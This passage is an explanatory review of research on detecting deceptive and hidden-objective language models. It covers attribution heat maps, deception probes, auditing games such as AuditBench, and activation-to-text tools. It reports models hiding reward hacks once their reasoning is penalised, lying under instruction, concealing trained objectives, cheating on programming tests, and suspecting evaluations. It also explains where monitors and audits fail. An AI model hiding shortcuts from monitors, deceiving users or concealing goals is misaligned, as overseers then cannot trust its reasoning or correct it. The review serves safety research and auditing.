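The hint experiments measure omissions in finished models, but training can make omissions more common when a model's written reasoning affects its score. Reward hacks are shortcuts that let a model score highly in training without doing the task properly. If a model is penalized for mentioning a reward hack in its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by not using the hack, or by using it without mentioning it.

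Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the scoring process could see the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

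Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise in the features that indicate shortcuts. About 11 of the original 100 would have been silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number that the model wrote about would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Silent shortcuts would therefore account for the whole increase, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

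Attribution applied only to the written reasoning can't reveal a shortcut that the model doesn't mention. There is no sentence about it to score or resample, so the method will assign the shortcut's importance to whatever the model did write. An overseer who wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore find out whether the model's training ever rewarded or penalized the content of that reasoning.

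## Looking for the tokens behind a deceptive answer

When a model lies, an attribution method at least has a false statement to score. The scores can show which words that statement depended on, but an honest answer may depend on the same words.

Suppose a company's assistant has a memo in its prompt saying that the Leeds office will close in March, and an instruction to keep the closure confidential. An employee asks whether the office is closing. One model answers "No", and another answers "I can't discuss that". When an overseer deletes the confidentiality instruction, both models answer "Yes, in March", and the probability of each original answer falls from 0.90 to 0.05. The instruction therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0.85 for both models. The heat maps look the same, although one model said something false and the other honestly refused.

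The scores show that the first model answers "Yes" without the instruction, so it probably hadn't just overlooked the memo. But the overseer can learn that the answer is false without a heat map, by comparing it with the memo. The scores also can't show whether the model was trying to mislead the employee or had taken "keep this confidential" as an order to deny the closure.

### The same words behind different answers

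Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was looking for a middle ground between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter, since a model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to tell him. Heat maps for the wrong letter and for a refusal would probably both highlight the mention of a weapon. An overseer could learn more by telling the model that it may refuse and checking whether the wrong letters disappear.

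A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think the prompt changed the model's beliefs about itself, in which case the false answer wasn't a lie. The word "Qwen" in the prompt should get a high attribution score whether the model was lying or believed its answer.

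*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The two versions have the same question and answer, word for word, and differ only in the background information in the system prompt. For example, "The brakes are fine" is honest if the seller's notes list the brakes as new, and deceptive if they list them as failing. A good attribution might highlight the notes in both versions, so the overseer would still have to read them to tell which answer is deceptive.

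Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for deception, using prompts that tell the model it is an honest or a deceptive assistant. They excluded the model's activations on those prompts from the probe's input, because the probe could otherwise succeed just by detecting the word "deceptive". A heat map that highlights this word is also uninformative, since anyone who reads the prompt can see that it asks for deception.

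A model's confidence in each word of its answer also isn't enough to show whether the answer is deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured the probability of each token that models chose and their uncertainty between alternatives. Some instructions to state falsehoods changed that uncertainty, but whether it rose or fell depended on the model.

### How an instruction to lie reaches the answer

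A heat map can also miss the instruction altogether. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. In a chat model, a few fixed formatting tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The researchers blocked attention from these tokens to chosen words in the prompt, five layers at a time, and measured how well the model still lied in 200 examples.

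Blocking attention to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12 disrupted the lie, and so did blocking attention to the subject of the question around layer 10. The last position before the answer then picked up the result from the formatting tokens, mainly around layer 13. The blocking results are good causal evidence that the lie relied on the instruction. But an attention map drawn from the start of the answer might show mostly formatting tokens. Im and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments, where the effect of a user's suggestion showed up at indents and line breaks.

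Huan and colleagues didn't find the same pattern when the model told the truth. But they made no comparison with refusals, which also require the model to combine an instruction with a question before it replies. It is therefore unclear whether a model that honestly declines to answer would use the same route.

### Tracing a probe's reading back to the words

One can ask which words made an answer look deceptive to a detector, rather than which words led to the answer. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tried this with six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and two DeepSeek reasoning models. They took exam questions, reduced each to two options, and had the models write a persuasive argument for one option. They counted an argument as deceptive if it supported the wrong option. Then they trained a probe to recognize deceptive arguments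 from the model's internal activity at the last token.

The probe's accuracy depended strongly on the size of the model. It was at chance (50%) for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, between 70% and 80% for the larger Qwen models (7 and 14 billion), and above 90% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The best layer was usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The probe may do worse on small models because they often don't know which option is right, so their activity can't reflect the difference.

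To trace a reading back to the text, Boxo and colleagues start from the probe's score

s = w · h

where h is the model's activity at the last token and w is the direction that the probe associates with deception. They compute the gradient of s back through the model to every input token. A token gets a red shade if it pushed the score towards deception and a blue one if it pushed the other way.

This explains the probe's reading, which can be quite different from explaining the answer. Suppose h consists of two numbers, and the model's next word depends only on the first while the probe reads only the second. If the word "undoubtedly" raises the second number, the map shades it dark red, although deleting it would not change what the model writes. In these experiments the probe also reads the activity after the argument is finished. The model argued for the wrong option because the prompt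 had assigned it that option, whatever the map highlights.

Results from Bajwa and Poesio suggest that, in practice, the direction that best detects a behaviour can differ from the one that best changes it. They found one deception direction in Llama 3.1 8B with logistic regression and another by taking the difference between the model's average deceptive and average honest activity. The logistic regression direction detected deception better, but adding the other direction to the model's activity changed its behaviour more effectively. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, it was the other way round.

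Many directions may also be available to trace. Boxo and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activity, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models. Each direction could produce a different heat map for the same argument.

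The token maps added little. Boxo and colleagues meant them to check that the probe had learned to detect deception and not something that accompanies it, but they show only one map, for an argument about what a strategic alliance is. They don't test whether deleting the red words changes the probe's reading, or compare the map with one from a probe trained on shuffled labels. They also acknowledge that asking a model for a false argument may not capture true deception. The same prompt asked for both the true and the false arguments, so the probe may have learned to recognize support for a wrong answer, which is useful but isn't the same as detecting an intention to mislead.

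### Finding the sentence where a model commits to deceiving

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where deceiving someone is advantageous, but don't ask them to deceive. The situations are a card game with bluffing, giving directions in a maze, selling investments, selling a used car, and negotiating a job offer. The rules determine whether an action counts as deceptive. For example, a card player deceives if the cards on the table don't match the player's claim.

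Merrill and Srivastava locate the decision to deceive by resampling. They generate 50 continuations from each point they test and count how many end in deception. If 10 of the 50 continuations that start just before a sentence end in deception, and 30 of the 50 that start just after it do, the rate rises from 20% to 60%. They call a rise of more than 30 percentage points a commitment to deceive. A 30-point rise is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce one at any one sentence.

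Testing every sentence would take too long, so the search starts by repeatedly halving the text to find where most continuations first become deceptive. It then runs eight more rounds on the stretch where the share of deceptive continuations rises most. Even so, collecting 100,000 reasoning traces took six weeks on 24 GPUs.

In one card game, the model weighed its tactics and then wrote a sentence beginning "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". The deception rate rose sharply at that sentence. Human readers also found such commitment sentences informative. When the reasoning they saw stopped just before the commitment sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases, compared with 79% when the sentence was included.

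Many deceptive traces had no such sentence. The table gives the share that did, and how well classifiers could recognize the commitment, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Deceptive traces with a commitment sentence | Words in the sentence | Attention, trained on four situations | Attention, trained on one situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 58% | 0.544 | 0.729 | 0.688 |
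| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 41% | 0.491 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 26% | 0.542 | 0.707 | 0.667 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16% | 0.482 | 0.673 | 0.636 |

For three of the four models, most deceptive traces contained no single sentence that an overseer could point to as the source of the deception. The deception rate in those traces may have risen gradually, as it did with unmentioned hints, or been high from the start.

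### What the attention features detected

Merrill and Srivastava always tested the classifiers on situations that they hadn't trained on. Words were nearly useless there, because a commitment to deceive sounds different in a card game and a car sale. The attention features did better. Most of them measure where the last token of a sentence directs its attention, for instance with the ratio

G = a / (a + b)

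where a is the average attention to each token of the current sentence and b is the average for an earlier stretch of text. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.01, G is 0.67. If G was 0.50 at the end of the previous sentence, it has risen by 0.17. Such changes from sentence to sentence were among the most useful features. How concentrated the attention was mattered less, and classifiers that used only this had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.60 after training on one situation.

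An AUROC of 0.73 is clearly above chance but too low for a useful alarm. If the scores of both kinds of sentence were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary sentences would catch only about a third of the commitments. With one commitment in every 50 sentences, it would raise about 14 false alarms for each correct one.

The classifiers may also be detecting that the model is making a decision, whether honest or deceptive. A sentence that begins "I think the best course of action is", for example, can introduce either kind. Merrill and Srivastava trained separate classifiers to recognize commitments to an honest action. With the same attention features, these had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71, about as good as the classifiers for deception.

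### Swapping attention heads between honest and deceptive reasoning

Next, Merrill and Srivastava looked for the attention heads that carry the commitment. They took a deceptive commitment sentence and an honest continuation of the same reasoning, and estimated the effect of replacing each head's activity in the deceptive sentence with its activity in the honest one. Their method, attribution patching, multiplies the difference in activity by the gradient. It is similar to gradient times input, but uses an honest continuation as the baseline instead of a blank.

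They selected the top-ranked heads in the card game, between 8 and 128 depending on the model, then did the replacement in the other situations. The table shows how far the probability of the deceptive sentence fell, averaged per token.

| Model | Selected heads, activity from an honest continuation | Selected heads, activity from unrelated deceptive sentences | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
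| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

For the two Qwen models, this is fairly good evidence that the selected heads carry information about whether to deceive, and that the same heads do so in different situations. The evidence is much weaker for GPT-OSS, where activity from other deceptive sentences lowered the probability almost as much as honest activity did. Most of that drop probably came from simply disturbing the heads. The measure also covers only the probability of one exact sentence, so a model could still tell the same lie in other words.

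Merrill and Srivastava checked for this in the smaller Qwen model by pushing the selected heads towards honesty while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. The share of continuations that ended in deception fell modestly, from 63% to 52%.

These scores are for attention heads, so an overseer can't tell from them which words in the prompt led to the lie. The deception labels can also be wrong, because in the maze any direction that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake. No prompt includes an instruction to lie, but the maze prompt gives the guide the goal of keeping the other player in the maze, and the job candidate can choose an action called "reject and claim a higher offer". A model may therefore be playing the part that the prompt describes, a problem Smith and colleagues raise about most tests of deception.

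### How much access and labelled data help

An overseer who only needs to detect lies, not explain them, can train a probe on labelled examples. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how the results depend on the auditor's resources. Four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the system prompt had told the model to deceive and the model wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe had no access to the system prompt.

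With 3,000 labelled transcripts but no access to the model's hidden layers, the probe's average AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92, so labelled data can make up for much of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it was 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Access helped some models more than others, because the text of the reply alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

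These figures hold only for the kind of lie in the training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie the probe hadn't seen. In one of the new tests, models pressured by a harmful request chose a different answer from their usual one, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Access to hidden layers made the results of that test slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to lie, which were absent in that test.

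Another of the new tests resembles the case of the Leeds office. A user states a harmful purpose, and the model falsely says it doesn't know the answer. An honest model could have said it knew the answer but wouldn't give it. Either reply would depend on the user's stated purpose, so a heat map that highlighted the words stating that purpose wouldn't distinguish the lie from the honest refusal.

### Accusing an honest model and clearing a deceptive one

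An overseer who sees a high attribution score on the confidentiality instruction may conclude that the model is lying when it has only refused. The overseer may also see no high scores on suspicious tokens and clear a model that has deceived someone.

An attribution map can show no suspicious tokens even when the answer is deceptive, for many reasons. Two passages may contain the same instruction, so deleting either one changes nothing. The instruction may act through formatting tokens that a reader ignores. The model may have committed to the lie in its own reasoning, so the answer no longer depends directly on the prompt. If training gave the model a habit of deceiving, the prompt may contain no suspicious words.

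Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and the map is clean for 60 of those and for 720 of the 900 honest ones. Then 60 of the 780 answers with a clean map are deceptive, or about 8%. This is close to the 10% rate among all answers, so a clean map provides very little reassurance. Of the 220 answers with a suspicious map, 40 are deceptive, or about 18%, which is a reason to look further but far from proof.

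For oversight, clearing a deceptive model is usually more dangerous than accusing an honest one. An accusation tends to lead to more tests, which may show that the model was honest. After clearing a model, an overseer may not run any more tests that could reveal the mistake.

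## Audits of models trained to hide a behaviour

To measure how often auditors wrongly clear a model, researchers train one to have a problem and deny it, then give it to auditors without telling them what the problem is. This test is harder than checking whether a heat map finds a planted shortcut, because the auditors don't know what to look for and there may be no single word that triggers the behaviour.

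### A model with a known reason for its behaviour

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wanted a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges, and their scores are sometimes wrong.

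The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models. In these documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal its objective.

The researchers used the other five biases to test why the model behaved this way. The model showed these five too, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only picked up 47 habits. It also exploited biases that it had just read about. In one prompt, a news article reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code, and the model put a needless code block into an answer about solar panels. It responded more to the supposed preferences of reward models than to those of other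 groups, such as mathematicians. When the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, the model did this far less.

A heat map would have been little help in finding this objective. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, the map for "chocolate" would probably highlight "omelette" and "recipe", and it would look the same for a model with a simple habit of adding chocolate. The knowledge about reward models is in the weights, so no token in the prompt represents it. In the solar panel test, however, the article is in the prompt, so a good attribution method might well highlight it.

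### Four teams with different access

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Two could use sparse autoencoders, which split the model's internal activity into features. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

| Team | Access | Hours to the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data, autoencoders allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
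| 2 | Model weights and training data, autoencoders allowed | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after 14+ | 70+ |

All three successful teams made the discovery by finding the invented documents, which were about 450 of the collection's 4.5 million texts (0.01%). They could then ask the model for the full list of biases or search the data for it.

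In Team 1, a single researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features were active at the full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to texts about biases in reward models. The researcher would have found it much sooner by looking at the word "behaviors", so the choice of token matters for autoencoders as well. Team 2 also used an autoencoder, after first collecting the model's odd behaviours in conversation.

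Team 3 had access to the weights but in practice only sampled text from the model. They forced its replies to begin with a hidden scratchpad and the words "I should remember not to mention", then generated hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team keywords to search for in the training data. (They found the first document slightly earlier, through a coincidence of invented names.)

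Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the training data, they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly.

The game had only four teams, of different sizes, so we can't use it to rank the techniques. It does suggest that the training data mattered more than the model's internals, since Team 3 succeeded without using the internals. Marks and colleagues later found more support for this when they entered Team 1's sentence into a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success is poor evidence that the autoencoder revealed something the model was hiding.

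Autoencoders did better than search when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour. A search based on a recipe with misplaced chocolate mostly failed to find the incriminating documents, but the features active during such a recipe included one for biases in reward models. Strengthening or weakening these features also changed how likely the model was to produce the behaviour. The change was often in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected, and they don't understand why, so they ranked features by the size of the effect regardless of direction.

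### AuditBench

Results from one model can't show which tools work in general, so in February 2026 Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 test models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate cleaned-up answers or by a stronger method that also penalizes confessions.

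An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 carries out the audits. It can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model in each configuration. These are some of the overall results:

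| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Each of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they don't use the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results.

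The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (adding a direction to the model's internal activity), the logit lens (which translates activity in a middle layer into a next-word prediction) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about internal activity). They raised average success from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, success stayed at about 34%. On models that received the stronger training, success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with ordinary chat.

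None of the tools in AuditBench scores the tokens in the prompt, so its results don't show how often an agent with token attributions would succeed. The poor results for other white-box tools are still a reason for caution.

The success rates are also hard to interpret because the agent gets ten guesses. If a successful list usually contains one correct prediction, only about 6% of the predictions made with the best tool are right. The share could be higher, since several predictions on a list may restate the same idea. But someone auditing a real model doesn't know which predictions are right and would have to investigate all ten.

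### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour without making the agent using it any more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes, each of which could also affect a person using heat maps.

Agents often use tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could force the start of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Heat maps require more choices than these tools, because the agent has to find a revealing response, pick the output token to explain, and choose a method and baseline.

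Finding the revealing response may be the hardest part. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. If the auditing agent wrote as an Anthropic researcher, a heat map of the reply might highlight "Anthropic", but by then the agent would already have thought of the right test. Agents with only ordinary chat rarely found this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. Agents did better with the helper that has the model write user messages, because many of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. With the weaker training against confession, agents using this helper succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

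Tools can also distract an agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report problems that it didn't have, which the agents then investigated. A heat map could easily have the same effect, since some word always has the highest score, even if the model has no hidden behaviour.

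Additional evidence can distract an agent even when it is good. In a later study of the 2025 model, agents with only the first-stage training data, which included the invented documents, did better than agents that also had the data from later training. The agents with both seem to have assumed that the problem came from later training, and they mostly searched that data.

The third cause is that recognizing a correct explanation is easier than thinking of one. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. Sparse autoencoders found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A heat map would probably highlight the test cases in the prompt. An honest programmer also pays attention to those, so the agent would still have to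 think of cheating as an explanation and then change the tests to see whether the code still works.

A tool can also help by suggesting what to ask the model. One model had learned from documents to respond sceptically to AI regulation when users ask about specific laws. Agents found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, whose features suggested a link to AI governance. They then confirmed the bias by asking the model about different policies. Agents succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the black-box tools with helpers. An attribution could be just as useful if it suggested the right question, even if it didn't accurately describe the model's reasons.

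### Test models that voice their bias

These success rates depend on the test models as well as the tools. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases. One group tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers rewarded only the choice of answer during training and asked for written reasoning later, when they tested the models.

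An AI agent then audited the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. For each model, the researchers measured how often its written reasoning openly used the bias when it gave the biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of audits that used only black-box tools. Some of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since the racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. Even so, the correlation suggests many audits succeeded because the model had practically stated its bias.

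The AuditBench results fit this pattern. Models trained on documents confessed more readily than models trained on conversations, and auditors found their behaviours more easily. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58.0% for the best black-box tool therefore partly reflects how the researchers trained the models, and it could be much lower for a model that seldom describes its behaviour.

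White-box results also depend on how researchers train the test models. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 small models from an earlier benchmark. These models follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had made them worse at general conversation and made their reasoning easy to distinguish from the starting model's. After gentler training, the logit lens, a white-box tool, tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. A white-box tool might therefore perform poorly because training had damaged the test model.

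There is no simple correction for this. Among the medical models with a racial bias, the bias showed more in the internal activity of those that kept more medical accuracy, but among those with a gender bias, it showed less in the ones that kept better conversational ability. Wang and colleagues say these correlations don't establish a cause.

The medical models would be good for testing token attributions because the cause of the biased answer is in the description of the patient. The researchers also have cases without that cause, so they could compare an attribution heat map with the effect of changing the description. In these audits they tested steering, sparse autoencoders and a tool that translates internal activity into likely words, but not token attributions.

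Artificial test models may also be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training tends to change a small part of a model in a way that is easy to interpret. A problem that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in artificial test models. The method compares each neuron with the same neuron before the additional training, so an outside auditor needs access to the earlier version of the model.

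The researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, but did not train them to mislead white-box tools. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018 that people can deliberately make attributions misleading. A method that works on models like these may therefore fail on a model trained to mislead it.

### Turning internal activity into text

A newer kind of tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity h at a single token and writes a text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to reproduce the activity. They train both copies to reduce the average of

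‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Nobody knows beforehand what the activity represents, so, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* puts it in plainer terms, a good explanation is one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Suppose the average error is 0.02, compared with 0.08 from always guessing the average activity. The texts then account for 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 75% of the variation. The trained tools reached 60 to 80%.

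Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to AI agents auditing the model from the 2025 game. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read the explanations for each part of the reply. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of known biases in reward models. These descriptions were most common at the formatting token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, where a reader of a heat map would be unlikely to look.

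The agents could find the hidden objective this way without any training data, whereas Team 4 had failed to find it through conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help. The tool's results depended on which layer it read, however. When a version of the tool read activity two thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

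This result is better for white-box tools than any on AuditBench, but it covers only one model. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the audited model, so it already contains what that model learned from the invented documents. Its statements about reward models may sometimes come from those documents rather than from the activity it is meant to describe. Such statements would still help an auditor find the objective, but they would be weaker evidence that the objective caused a particular answer.

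The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers also ran a kind of erasure test, deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify individual false claims.

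In an informal experiment, one researcher ran a similar single-word test on 84 AuditBench models, including versions not trained against confessing. The spread of word scores looked much the same whichever behaviour the model had. The experiment used only five runs per model and scored words in the explanations rather than in the prompt, so it is very weak evidence about heat maps.

A claim about what the model suspects is harder to check than a claim about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test appeared when expected. They read the tool's explanations at 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting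 the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. But in the blackmail test, the model's written reasoning revealed suspicion more often than the tool did, because the tool sampled only 50 tokens of a very long response.

Attribution can help check what these tools suggest. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations at the answer mentioned deception, but explanations at earlier tokens didn't, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used gradients to score the model's internal features. A feature for numbers ending in 91, which came from the model's own calculation, scored higher than one for the tool's result. This is good evidence about where the answer came from, but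 it doesn't explain why the model left out the conflict.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, where the question is often what the model was thinking or which parts of the context influenced its decision.

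Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. That seems right, because their output can correctly identify one model's hidden objective but can also include made-up details about the contents of an ordinary text.
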